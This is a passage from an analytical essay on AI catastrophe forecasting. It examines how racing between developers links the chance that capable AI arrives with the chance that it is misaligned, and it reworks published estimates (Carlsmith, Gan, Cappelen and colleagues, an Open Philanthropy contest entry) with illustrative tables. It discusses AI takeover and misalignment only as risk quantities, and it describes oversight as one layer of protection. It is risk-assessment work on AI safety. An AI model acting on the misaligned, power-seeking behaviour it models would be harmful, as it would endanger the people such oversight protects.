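The evidence therefore gives an estimator reasonable support for the direction of both effects but very little for their size. Under Gan's baseline, the gap in the misalignment factor could be 69 points if racing is compared with an unrestricted common rule. It is 28 points if the rule can delay takeoff by no more than a year, and 21 points in the lower calibration. The AI Futures Project's example gives a gap of 35 points between full speed and a restrained race. With the race weights and capability factors held fixed, the dependence shift would be more than three times as large for a 69-point gap as for a 21-point gap.

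Three of the four figures rest on the same 75 percent, so the range doesn't reflect independent opinions, but it may still fairly show how much the answer depends on assumptions that nobody can yet test. An estimator who can't choose between the figures can enter their average for each scenario. Because the scenario mixture is a weighted sum of the misalignment factors, this gives the same headline estimate as calculating a mixture for each set of values and averaging the results. The shortcut fails if different misalignment values go with different capability factors. For example, someone who thinks alignment is harder if takeoff is fast needs to multiply each misalignment value by its own capability factor and average only at the end.

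## Could racing and misalignment risk move in opposite directions?

In nearly every example so far, capable AI has been more dangerous in a race than under a coordinated pace. Suppose we swap the misalignment factors in the original two-scenario example, so that the factor is 10 percent in the intense race and 40 percent under the coordinated pace. The capability factors stay at 80 and 40 percent, and the two scenarios remain equally likely.

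| | Product, intense race | Product, coordinated pace | Independent baseline | Scenario mixture | Dependence shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race more dangerous | 32% | 4% | 15% | 18% | +3 points |
| Race less dangerous | 8% | 16% | 15% | 12% | −3 points |

The averages are the same in both rows, so multiplying them gives 15 percent either way. An estimator who is sure that racing matters but unsure in which direction can't tell whether 15 percent is too low or too high.

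Developers might hold back when AI looks dangerous, in which case most races would happen in futures where alignment is fairly easy. Slowing down might also increase the risk, for example by letting a careless rival take the lead. Either effect would make the dependence shift smaller or even negative, but only the second would be a reason to keep racing.

### When danger holds developers back

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows how danger could restrain a race. In its model, disaster can strike only when the leading firm is ahead of a safety threshold. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing at full speed with pacing, which means advancing only as fast as the threshold. The threshold moves at a fraction g of full speed. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability advances.

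Two firms that race gain (1 − g)(α − β) in profit growth compared with two firms that pace. If the hazard is lower than this, both firms do better by racing than by pacing, and pacing doesn't last. A firm whose rival will race regardless gives up (1 − g)α by slowing down, which is more because the rival's progress cuts into its profit either way. It will slow down alone only if the hazard exceeds this amount. Between the two cutoffs, either racing or pacing can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

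In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one-half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The actual hazard may rise as firms move further past the threshold, so the table uses an effective hazard, the constant rate that would cause the same expected loss to firms that race forever.

| Effective hazard | What can persist |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
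| Above 1 | Pacing, but not unconditional racing |

The example has an effective hazard of 0.9. Two firms that start level at the threshold each earn 0.40 per unit of starting profit if both pace and about 0.34 if both race. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns slightly less than it would by racing too, so neither firm wants to slow down first.

If futures differ mainly in how hazardous it is to outrun safety, this result puts most races in the less hazardous ones. But if they differ mainly in how quickly safety research advances, racing is more likely in the more dangerous futures, where that research is slow. Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs because firms give up less speed by pacing. Restraint also has to begin early. Once capability is far beyond the threshold, the leader keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

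Countries may face a similar choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race toward superintelligence or pause. In the model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure derived from surveys of AI researchers. If both states consider a catastrophe bad enough compared with the benefit of winning safely, both pause out of self-interest. If they are less concerned about catastrophe, both race, especially when they are evenly matched. In between, they may both prefer a mutual pause but not trust each other, or the leader may pause while the weaker state races to catch up.

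*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* simplifies the choice further. A country that builds superintelligence alone gains W if the AI is aligned and loses D if it is not. If the probability of misalignment is q, building is worse than a mutual pause when

q > W ÷ (W + D).

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent risk reaches this threshold. Above it, neither country gains by breaking a mutual pause. But neither gains by leaving a mutual race, because a country that stops while its rival builds faces the same risk of doom and also loses the contest. The danger can therefore keep a pause in place without being enough to end a race. Carlsmith compares the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which cooperation is best for everyone but makes sense only for players who expect the others to cooperate.

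### How well developers would have to judge the danger

All these results depend on how much danger decision-makers perceive. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived danger is rising, citing a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, and polling in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. They still think the room for a moratorium is currently limited. If public worry rose equally in all futures, it would lower the weight on an intense race without changing the sign of the dependence. The sign would change only if developers worried more in the futures where alignment is actually harder.

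An example shows how accurately developers would have to judge the difficulty of alignment. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, the misalignment risk is 20 percent in a race and 5 percent under a coordinated pace. If it is hard, the risks are 70 and 40 percent. Racing raises the risk in both cases. Developers race if they think alignment is easy and coordinate if they think it is hard. The capability factors are 80 and 40 percent, as before.

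| How often developers judge correctly | Misalignment factor, race | Misalignment factor, coordinated | Independent baseline | Scenario mixture | Dependence shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 45% | 22.5% | 20.25% | 22.5% | +2.25 points |
| 70% | 35% | 29.5% | 19.35% | 19.9% | +0.55 points |
| 90% | 25% | 36.5% | 18.45% | 17.3% | −1.15 points |
| 100% | 20% | 40% | 18% | 16% | −2 points |

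The shift becomes negative once developers are right more than about 76 percent of the time. With perfect judgment, races are safer on average, but only because they take place where alignment is easy. Racing still makes AI more dangerous in every future.

In the example, all developers share one opinion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even responsible developers are likely to disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious one may determine the outcome. Suppose that five developers independently judge whether alignment is hard, that each is right 90 percent of the time, and that a race begins if any of them thinks it is easy. When alignment is hard, all five recognize it only 59 percent of the time. The misalignment factors are then about 35 percent in a race and 40 percent under a coordinated pace, and the shift is about −0.5 points. It remains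 negative because coordination now requires all five developers to think alignment is hard, which is strong evidence that it is. If each developer is right only 80 percent of the time, the shift is close to zero.

Nobody has measured how well developers judge alignment difficulty, and their behavior gives little reason to expect strong restraint. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Amodei and Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, have both put the risk at 10 percent or more. At that level, a pause would be stable if they consider doom at least nine times as bad as winning is good, but their companies still compete. An estimator might therefore narrow the gap between the misalignment factors in a race and under coordination, but would need a specific reason to make the race factor the lower of the two.

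### When danger does not slow the race

The payoffs in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* show why a shared catastrophe may not deter either of two rivals. Each decides whether to deploy AI worth V, at a cost of I. The AI is aligned with probability π, and otherwise both rivals suffer a loss of D. If the loser of the race gets nothing, the payoffs are

deploying first = πV − (1 − π)D − I

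letting the rival deploy = −(1 − π)D.

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a rival compares them. Deploying first is better whenever V is greater than I ÷ π, however large D is.

With I at 10, π at 80 percent and D at 500, a rival will deploy once the AI is worth 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only if the AI is worth at least 137.5. The paper calls the range between these values the "suicide region" because rivals there deploy even though their expected payoff is negative. If D doubles to 1,000, the upper value rises to 262.5 and the lower one stays at 12.5.

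Unlike the size of the catastrophe, the probability of misalignment doesn't cancel completely. If π falls from 80 to 40 percent, the deployment threshold rises from 12.5 to 25 because the winner is less likely to enjoy the prize. A higher risk of misalignment therefore still discourages deployment, but far less than the danger warrants. With D at 500 and π at 40 percent, deployment has a positive expected payoff only above 775.

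Danger can even speed up the race if each rival believes its own AI is safer. Deploying first then brings an extra benefit equal to D times the perceived difference in safety. If a rival thinks its own AI has an 80 percent chance of being aligned and its competitor's has a 78 percent chance, the benefit is 500 × 0.02, or 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment. A larger catastrophe makes this rival more eager to go first. If fear of catastrophe is greatest where the danger is greatest, the result is a positive dependence shift.

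For the same reason, the paper predicts that a limited AI disaster would do little to slow the race unless it led to new rules that change the payoffs, such as liability for unsafe deployment or a requirement to share the winnings. OpenAI's pause in training after the Hugging Face break-in suggests that incidents can have some effect without such rules. The pause is still consistent with the model, which predicts that developers respond to losses their rivals don't share, because the breach was a problem for OpenAI in particular.

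The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one rival waits, the other will deploy anyway, at the same risk. If waiting can lead the other to wait too, it may prevent the catastrophe, and D again affects the choice to deploy. The paper contrasts AI with nuclear deterrence on this point, because a country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive if its enemy also refrains.

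Fudenberg and Koh show in *Racing to Ruin* that things can go almost as badly without this assumption. Both firms in the model know the danger, and when it is high, each would stop if the other did. But if each would find out only after a long delay that the other had stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. If each also suspects strongly enough that the other would never stop, racing until disaster is the only possible outcome. Faster monitoring doesn't always help, because at intermediate levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

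In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, hidden progress can also undermine pacing. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces gains a lead before the rival can respond. If the pacing firm advances at half speed and new models stay hidden for six months, the secret lead equals three months of full-speed work. Between the two hazard cutoffs, pacing can last only if the delay in detection is short enough. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any delay, but so can mutual racing. A forecaster should therefore not assume that AI companies would stop racing just because they knew the danger.

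### Could slowing down make AI more dangerous?

The worry about careless rivals applies most clearly when only one side slows down. In Carlsmith's contest between two countries, the risk of extinction is 50 percent if the more careful country wins and 60 percent if its rival does, so an even race carries a 55 percent risk. If the more careful country drops out, the risk rises to 60 percent, but if both hold back, it falls to 10 percent.

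This concern mainly affects the restrained race, where the limits may not bind every rival. Suppose the misalignment factor is 40 percent in an intense race, 45 percent in a restrained race and 10 percent under a coordinated pace. With race weights of 70, 20 and 10 percent and capability factors of 80, 60 and 40 percent, the dependence shift is 0.8 points, compared with 1.3 points if the restrained race had the intermediate risk of 25 percent used earlier. Partial restraint can therefore have the highest misalignment risk without making the overall dependence negative, as long as full coordination is much safer.

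Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reply that a country's decision to race makes its rivals more likely to race, so it can't treat their speed as fixed. They also doubt that the first country to build AGI would necessarily dominate the others, since rivals may steal its models or sabotage its data centers. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* argues that who leads hardly matters, because the race probably ends in extinction whoever is ahead. That argument holds if the risk of extinction is, say, 95 percent under one leader and 97 percent under another, but not if the two risks are 10 and 30 percent.

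Another argument is that alignment researchers need the most advanced models to study and to use as assistants, so slower AI progress would also slow alignment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be partly true but point out that racing shortens the time available at each level of capability. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models. Less safety work is then finished by the time AI reaches a given level, even if more gets done per year. Much safety research also consists of testing whether a model is dangerous, which is of little use if nobody can stop development when tests show that it is.

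An agreement to slow AI development could become dangerous if it collapsed. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises this problem for the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the United States and China, which would pause improvements in AI software from about 2030 but let computing power keep growing. Total computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year at the start of the pause would therefore be about 25 times as fast if the deal failed in 2033, taking about two weeks, and roughly 600 times as fast if it failed in 2040, taking less than a day.

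The deal is meant to prevent a breakout by letting each side destroy the other's data centers. Forethought doubts that a government would do so, since it would lose its own data centers in return and possibly much of its economy. Forethought suggests limiting hardware first and letting software improve slowly.

*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* dismisses the concern about accumulated computing power on the grounds that automating AI research will speed up progress far more. That may answer the worry about a short pause before automation, but not Forethought's concern about how fast automated research would run once it had thousands of times more computing power. A better reply is that the years of agreement would also allow more safety research, so a late explosion would start from greater knowledge. No one knows whether that knowledge would make up for having only days to apply it.

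An estimator can calculate how unreliable an agreement would have to be before coordination became as dangerous as a race. Among the coordinated futures in which capable AI arrives, the break-even share in which the agreement has collapsed is, with m again the misalignment factor,

(m in a race − m if the agreement holds) ÷ (m if it collapses − m if it holds).

| View of alignment | Race | Agreement holds | Agreement collapses | Break-even share |
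|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 10% | 5% | 60% | 9% |
| Intermediate | 40% | 10% | 80% | 43% |
| Pessimistic | 90% | 40% | 99% | 85% |

These figures are invented, but the pattern matches Forethought's conclusion. Someone who already expects disaster has much less to lose from a failed agreement than an optimist does. The share in the table is higher than the overall chance of collapse because a collapse makes capable AI more likely to arrive within the time horizon.

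If the estimator sorts futures by how intense the race is at the end of 2028, an agreement that fails in 2033 still belongs to the coordinated scenario. Both of that scenario's factors should therefore account for the possibility of failure. An estimator who imagines only successful agreements will set the scenario's misalignment factor too low and exaggerate the dependence shift.

Some objections to slowing down concern harms outside the misalignment factor. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that enforcing a global pause would increase the risk of permanent global tyranny. A headline estimate covering every AI-related catastrophe would need a separate term for that risk, while one limited to misaligned AI would exclude it, however strongly it counted against a pause.

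### Observing a race is different from causing one

A race scenario's misalignment factor is the right number for forecasting the headline catastrophe estimate, whatever caused the race. It doesn't measure how stopping the race would change misalignment risk, because futures with races may differ from those without them in many other ways.

In the example with easy and hard alignment, developers with perfect judgment race only when alignment is easy. Coordination in those futures would have cut the capability factor from 80 to 40 percent and the misalignment factor from 20 to 5 percent, lowering their product from 16 to 2 percent. This benefit doesn't appear in a comparison of the race and coordinated scenarios, because the product is also 16 percent in the coordinated scenario, where both factors are 40 percent.

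The capability factor can mislead in a similar way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list the belief that AGI is feasible soon as the first assumption behind the case for racing, and Roussel and colleagues' model also has more racing when states are confident that superintelligence is possible. The same belief attracts investment that would bring AI sooner even without a rival, and if the belief is correct, AI would arrive fairly soon anyway. So if races are much more common in futures where developers believe AI is near, AI would tend to arrive sooner in futures with races even if racing itself did not speed it up.

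| Developers' belief | Futures out of 100 | Futures with a race | Capability factor with a race | Capability factor with coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is near | 50 | 40 | 90% | 80% |
| AI is distant | 50 | 10 | 40% | 30% |

Capable AI arrives in 40 of the 50 futures with a race and in 20 of the 50 with coordination. These rates match the 80 and 40 percent in the original example, so with misalignment factors of 40 and 10 percent the headline estimate is again 18 percent. But racing itself adds only 10 points to the capability factor, whether or not developers think AI is near. The other 30 points of the 40-point gap arise because races are more common when they do.

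Suppose a treaty turned every race into a coordinated pace and lowered the misalignment factor to 10 percent. Capable AI would still arrive in 35 of the 50 futures that would have had a race. Catastrophes in those 50 futures would fall from 16 to 3.5, and the headline estimate would fall to 5.5 percent. Assuming that these futures would become just like the other coordinated ones would give 4 percent, which is close because most of the benefit comes from safer AI.

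The error is much larger for a treaty that delays AI without making it safer. Judging by the scenario factors, such a treaty would halve catastrophes in the race futures, from 16 to 8, but it would actually reduce them only to 14.

The opposite mistake is to put a causal estimate into a forecast without adjusting it. Gan's 75 and 6 percent, for example, describe the same world without and with a common rule. They can serve as misalignment factors for a race and a coordinated pace only if alignment is equally hard in the futures where each occurs. An estimator who thinks developers would coordinate mainly after alarming evidence about alignment should use a figure above 6 percent for the coordinated scenario, even if Gan is right about the rule's effect.

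## How far do published estimates move when racing is mixed in?

Most published estimates give one set of probabilities, with no separate figures for an intense race and a coordinated pace. Adding racing to them requires inputs that nobody has published, so every race-specific number below is illustrative unless credited to a source. The illustrative numbers can show which estimates would move a lot and which would hardly move if racing mattered as much as many people suspect, but they can't establish the correct overall probability.

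### Carlsmith's 5 percent

Carlsmith's six premises multiply to 5.1 percent, and his comments on them suggest where racing would matter. He lists competition among the reasons developers might knowingly deploy systems that could be misaligned. He expects less responsible developers to use such systems first and the others to feel pressure to follow. He also says that rapid gains in capability leave less time to learn from early failures, which makes damage harder to contain. A race would probably also attract money that makes powerful systems affordable sooner. Only the last premise has no obvious connection with racing.

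The next table assumes that an intense race and a coordinated pace are equally likely. Each of the first five premises gets a higher value in the race, and the two values average to Carlsmith's figure.

| Premise | Intense race (illustrative) | Coordinated pace (illustrative) | Average (Carlsmith's figure) | Given the earlier premises | Chance of a race if the premises so far hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
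| APS systems are possible and affordable | 80% | 50% | 65% | 65% | 62% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 90% | 70% | 80% | 82% | 67% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build | 55% | 25% | 40% | 45% | 82% |
| Deployed systems seek power and do great damage | 80% | 50% | 65% | 75% | 88% |
| Nearly all of humanity loses power | 50% | 30% | 40% | 48% | 92% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 92% |
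| **Product** | **15.0%** | **1.2%** | **5.1%** | **8.1%** | |

If Carlsmith's figures were averages over all futures, mixing in racing would raise the headline estimate from 5.1 to 8.1 percent, a dependence ratio of 1.59. The estimate rises because each premise that comes true is further evidence of a race. As the last column shows, the chance that developers raced starts at 50 percent and reaches 92 percent by the time humanity has lost power. Someone with these beliefs who conditioned properly would have put the chance that alignment is difficult at 45 percent instead of 40, and the chance of great damage at 75 percent instead of 65.

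Only about half of the 3 extra points come from the link between capability and misalignment. The first two premises, the capability factor, multiply to 72 percent in the race and 35 percent under coordination. The other four multiply to 20.9 and 3.6 percent, respectively. Multiplying the averages of these two factors gives 6.5 percent. The link between the factors therefore accounts for 1.6 of the extra points, and links among the premises within each factor account for the other 1.4. With only these two factors, the ratio is 1.25.

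The shift shrinks faster than the gaps between the race and coordinated values do. If every gap were half as wide, the headline estimate would be 5.9 percent, and the shift would fall from 3 points to 0.7. An estimator who thinks racing has a modest effect on each premise therefore has little to correct, even with five premises moving together.

All of this assumes that Carlsmith's figures are averages, but he wrote each premise as conditional on the earlier ones, and his comments suggest that he tried to estimate them that way. He remarks that the probability of damaging failures "goes up a lot" given strong incentives and a hard alignment problem. He also judges that a world that has already suffered over $1 trillion of damage is in serious trouble. If he conditioned fully, the overall estimate stays at 5.1 percent however strongly racing links the premises.

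The scenario values must then be lower than those in the table. If we keep the same gaps but lower the values until the conditional probabilities match Carlsmith's, the product is 9.7 percent in the race and 0.6 percent under coordination, which again average to 5.1 percent. Multiplying the premises' averages would now give 2.9 percent. The dependence ratio rises to 1.76, but the published headline estimate doesn't change.

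Carlsmith probably conditioned in part, since he reasons from one premise to the next in his comments but doesn't describe asking how much more likely a race becomes as the premises come true. If so, the corrected headline estimate would lie between 5.1 and 8.1 percent on these illustrative inputs. That range is narrower than his own uncertainty, as he reports that his central estimate moved between about 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. The correction is still worth making because leaving out a positive dependence always lowers the estimate, whereas mood can move it either way.

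### A scenario tree that starts with competition

In 2023 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest on AI risk. One of its two questions asked how likely an existential catastrophe from loss of control over AGI is, given that AGI is developed by 2070 (Schukraft and Favaloro 2023). That condition sets the capability factor to 100 percent. Answers can't show whether the arrival of AGI is itself evidence of misalignment, because they cover only futures in which AGI arrives.

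One contest entry, *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, makes competition an explicit variable. It starts from a 26 percent chance of some AGI-related catastrophe, recoverable or not, and sorts those catastrophes with a tree of four variables. Its answer to the contest's question is about 6 percent. It adds another 6 percent for existential catastrophes in which people keep control of the AI but use it in ways that worsen, for example, a pandemic or a nuclear war.

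The tree starts with competition, which has a 60 percent chance of being intense and a 40 percent chance of being mild. The remaining variables are, in order, takeoff speed, whether one AI system dominates or several coexist, and whether the AI is misaligned. The probabilities for each variable depend on the outcomes of all the earlier ones, as the chain rule requires. According to the entry, its final estimates don't depend much on the order of the variables. Multiplying the probabilities along the branches gives the following figures.

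| Among AGI-related catastrophes | Intense competition | Mild competition | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 50% | 30% | 42% |
| One dominant AI | 45% | 57.5% | 50% |
| Misaligned AI | 69% | 57% | 64% |
| Misaligned AI, if takeoff is fast | 74% | 66% | 72% |
| Misaligned AI, if takeoff is slow | 63.5% | 52.5% | 58% |

The entry's summary lists 40 percent for a fast takeoff and 54 percent for one dominant AI, but the tree implies 42 and 50 percent. The summary's figures match an average of the branches that ignores how likely each one is. The discrepancy is harmless here, but a scenario mixture depends on this weighting, and the error would be larger if the weights were more uneven.

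AGI is certain in this tree, so fast takeoff is its closest equivalent to a capability factor that varies with competition. If fast takeoff and misalignment were independent, they would occur together in 26.8 percent of the catastrophes. With competition as the only link between them, this rises to 27.4 percent, about 1.02 times the independent figure. The full tree gives about 30 percent, or 1.12 times the independent figure.

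Competition thus accounts for only 0.6 of the 3.3 extra points. Its effect is small because it changes the probability of fast takeoff by 20 points and that of misalignment by only 12. With gaps of 40 and 30 points, as in the original two-scenario example, the same 60–40 weights would give a shift of 2.9 points. The other 2.7 points come from residual dependence, because the entry gives misalignment a higher probability after a fast takeoff at either level of competition. A fast takeoff may directly make misalignment more likely by leaving less time to solve alignment, or two levels of competition may be too coarse.

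A more serious limitation of the contest entry's tree as evidence about racing is that all its probabilities are conditional on an AGI-related catastrophe having occurred. Its 60 percent is therefore the probability of intense competition given a catastrophe, whereas a mixture needs the probability across all futures with AGI. If catastrophe were twice as likely under intense competition as under mild, that probability would be only 43 percent. Using 60 percent as the weight on intense competition in a new mixture would then count the danger of racing twice.

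Looking only at catastrophes can also distort the link between competition and misalignment. Suppose that intense competition and misalignment each have a 50 percent chance, that they are independent, and that catastrophe happens if either or both are present. Out of 100 futures, 75 end in catastrophe. Misalignment is present in half of the catastrophes with intense competition, but in all of those without it, since nothing else could have caused them. Among catastrophes, the two therefore look negatively related even though they are independent. The 12-point gap in the tree could likewise be smaller or larger than the gap across all futures, depending on how catastrophes come about.

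Changing the condition affects the entry's numbers more than competition does. The entry calculates the 26 percent from forecasts on the site Metaculus, where forecasters put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 38 percent and the chance that AI would be its cause at 46 percent. It multiplies these to get 17 percent, then divides by a 65 percent chance of AGI by 2070. This assumes that AI causes no such catastrophe unless AGI arrives by 2070, although AGI could arrive in 2080 and cause one before 2100.

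The entry then describes its 11.7 percent total for existential catastrophes as close to the 12 percent that Metaculus forecasts imply, but only the 11.7 percent is conditional on AGI by 2070. Multiplying it by the same 65 percent removes that condition and gives 7.6 percent, more than 4 points below the Metaculus figure. An estimator should resolve this discrepancy before mixing racing into the entry's headline estimate. That estimate also doesn't need to be multiplied by 1.02 or 1.12, because it already includes a higher chance of misalignment, and a harder recovery, under intense competition.

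### Four layers of safety

Another way to break up the headline estimate is to list the ways humanity might survive. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four in *AI Survival Stories*. In a technical plateau, the science proves too hard and AI never becomes extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. If extremely powerful AI arrives anyway, its goals may give it no reason to destroy humanity, or people may reliably detect and disable the systems that would. Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail. The table gives the chances of success the paper tries out for each layer, assuming the layers before it have failed.

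| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The paper's estimates come from sample outlooks, not a survey. One is a hesitant pessimist who gives each of four layers a 5 to 25 percent chance of working, for which the paper reports a risk of about 24 to 81 percent. The lower end should be 32 percent, because four layers that each fail 75 percent of the time all fail 32 percent of the time. The paper concludes that the risk is probably at least 5 percent, since a lower figure requires considerable confidence in some of the layers.

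Racing could weaken three of the four. Cappelen and colleagues describe AI development as a race that no single participant can stop, which makes a ban hard to achieve. They also expect developers to keep making safe systems more powerful, which strains oversight. A race would leave less time for alignment. Only the technical plateau depends mainly on the science, which is the same whether or not companies compete.

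The moderate optimist assumes that each layer fails half the time, which gives a 6.25 percent chance of destruction. If a ban, alignment and oversight instead each fail 70 percent of the time in an intense race and 30 percent under a coordinated pace, the chance is 17.2 percent in the race and 1.4 percent under coordination. If the two scenarios are equally likely, the average is 9.25 percent, or 1.48 times the original estimate. The race and coordination inputs are again illustrative.

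As with Carlsmith, this applies only if the 50 percent figures are averages. Cappelen and colleagues compare their method to tossing up to four coins, continuing only while each comes up tails. In a version with racing, someone may have swapped in three coins weighted toward tails. After a few tails, one should suspect the swap and consider tails more likely on later tosses. A moderate optimist reasoning this way would put the failure rates at 50 percent for each plateau, 58 percent for alignment and 64 percent for oversight, which multiply to 9.25 percent. If the optimist has already allowed for this and still says 50 percent each time, the product remains 6.25 percent.

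Racing's effect on the result also depends on how safe the layers seemed at first. Suppose racing raises or lowers the failure rates of the same three layers by 8 points.

| Outlook | Failure rate per layer | In a race (illustrative) | Under coordination (illustrative) | Chance of destruction without dependence | With racing mixed in | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 10% | 18% | 2% | 0.010% | 0.029% | 2.9 |
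| Moderate optimist | 50% | 58% | 42% | 6.25% | 6.7% | 1.08 |
| Pessimist | 90% | 98% | 82% | 65.6% | 67.2% | 1.02 |

The strong optimist's risk nearly triples, because 8 points is almost as large as the failure rate. At least with a shift of this size, dependence weakens the optimist's argument more than the conclusion, because the four layers protect less well than four independent ones would, but the risk is still tiny, far below 5 percent.

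A calculation near the 5 percent threshold is more sensitive. Cappelen and colleagues point out that someone who gives powerful AI at least a 20 percent chance of arriving must put survival through alignment or oversight at 75 percent or more to keep the total below 5 percent. The total is the capability factor multiplied by the misalignment factor. Suppose a race and coordination are equally likely, and powerful AI has a 30 percent chance of arriving in a race and 10 percent under coordination. If it destroys humanity in 35 and 15 percent of the futures where it arrives, the two factors still average 20 and 25 percent, but the total is 6 percent. To get back to 5 percent, this person would need to reduce the misalignment factor by a sixth in both scenarios, which raises the average chance of survival from 75 to about 79 percent.

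These numbers fit the paper's question poorly in one respect, because the question covers a few thousand years and today's rivalry between AI companies may end much sooner. Racing could link the layers over that whole period only if competition persisted or its early effects were irreversible. The 70 and 30 percent figures would fit an estimate for the next ten years better, although the chance of a technical plateau would also change over that shorter period.

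### Gan's figures at different horizons

Unlike the other estimates, Gan's model of the takeoff period gives both a speed and a risk for each scenario. In the model, three racing labs finish the period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, the period takes 69 months and the chance is 5.8 percent. To mix the two scenarios, we only need to add equal weights for racing and the common rule.

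Suppose the horizon is 36 months after takeoff starts, and a catastrophe counts only if the takeoff has finished by then. The capability factor is 100 percent in the race and zero under the common rule, so it averages 50 percent, while the misalignment factor averages about 40 percent. Multiplying these averages gives a baseline of about 20 percent, but the mixture is half of the race's 75 percent, or 37.5 percent. The mixture is 1.86 times the baseline, close to the maximum of 2 that a 50 percent capability factor allows. If the horizon is late enough for both takeoffs to finish, the capability factor is 100 percent in both scenarios, and the baseline and the mixture are both about 40 percent.

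Counting only finished takeoffs is crude, because AI could cause a catastrophe before a takeoff finishes. This makes little difference to the headline result, since the whole risk under the common rule is only 5.8 percent, and including all of it would raise the 36-month mixture from 37.5 to at most 40.4 percent. The 20 percent baseline is the questionable number, because it applies the danger of a race to slow takeoffs, and vice versa.

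Gan also reports variants of the model, which show how long the dependence lasts. The two scenarios again have equal weights, and the baseline and mixture are estimated at a horizon when only the racing labs have finished.

| Version of the model | Takeoff, racing | Takeoff, common rule | Risk, racing | Risk, common rule | Baseline | Mixture | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 18 months | 69 months | 75% | 5.8% | 20.2% | 37.5% | 1.86 |
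| Rule may delay takeoff by 12 months at most | 18 months | 30 months | 75% | 47% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 1.23 |
| Lower danger | 18 months | about 48 months | 25% | 3.8% | 7.2% | 12.5% | 1.74 |
| Slower technology | 36 months | 84 months | 75% | 4% | 19.8% | 37.5% | 1.90 |

The 48-month figure in the lower-danger case comes from Gan's formula for arrival dates. Cutting the full-speed risk from 75 to 25 percent barely changes the ratio, though it shrinks the shift from 17 percentage points to 5. The limit on delay matters more, because a rule that can add only 12 months leaves much more of the danger, and the dependence disappears after month 30 instead of month 69. With slower technology, the dependence begins 18 months later but still lasts four years.

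Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of AI takeover range from 7 percent with strong international cooperation to 75 percent with almost no safety effort. They would give a similar ratio of 1.83 if only the most dangerous scenario had finished. Any pair of risks with a large gap gives a ratio near 2 when the weights are equal and only the race has finished, so the similarity doesn't confirm Gan's ratio. But Greenblatt's cooperative scenario allows about ten years for safety work, so the dependence could last longer than in Gan's model.

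In practice, the change is more gradual because nobody knows when takeoff will start. The next table assumes, for illustration, that takeoff is equally likely to start in January of any year from 2028 to 2032, whether or not labs race. It takes the durations and risks from Gan's main case.

| Horizon | Capability factor, race | Capability factor, common rule | Independent baseline | Scenario mixture | Dependence ratio |
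|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2030 | 40% | 0% | 8.1% | 15.0% | 1.86 |
| End of 2032 | 80% | 0% | 16.2% | 30.0% | 1.86 |
| End of 2034 | 100% | 40% | 28.3% | 38.7% | 1.37 |
| End of 2035 | 100% | 60% | 32.3% | 39.2% | 1.21 |
| End of 2037 | 100% | 100% | 40.4% | 40.4% | 1.00 |

Between 2032 and 2037 the baseline estimate more than doubles, while the mixture estimate rises by only about a third. An estimator who ignored dependence would conclude that most of the danger comes after 2032, but in the mixture nearly three-quarters of it has passed by then. This error matters to anyone deciding how soon a safety measure must be ready, even though both methods eventually give the same total. If racing also made takeoff start earlier, the early dependence could be even stronger.

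Equal weights exaggerate the ratio if a race is already likely. The weights suggested earlier were 70 percent for an intense race, 20 percent for a restrained race and 10 percent for a coordinated pace. Gan's rule with the 12-month limit roughly approximates the restrained race. With these weights, the baseline at 24 months is 43.7 percent and the mixture is 52.5 percent, a ratio of 1.20. By 36 months the restrained race has also finished, and the baseline is 56.2 percent and the mixture 61.9 percent, a ratio of 1.10. The headline estimate is much higher than with equal weights, but most of the increase is a level effect.

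Like any direct use of Gan's figures as scenario factors, these mixtures assume that alignment is equally hard whether labs race or coordinate.

### Why surveys that ask for one number can't reveal dependence

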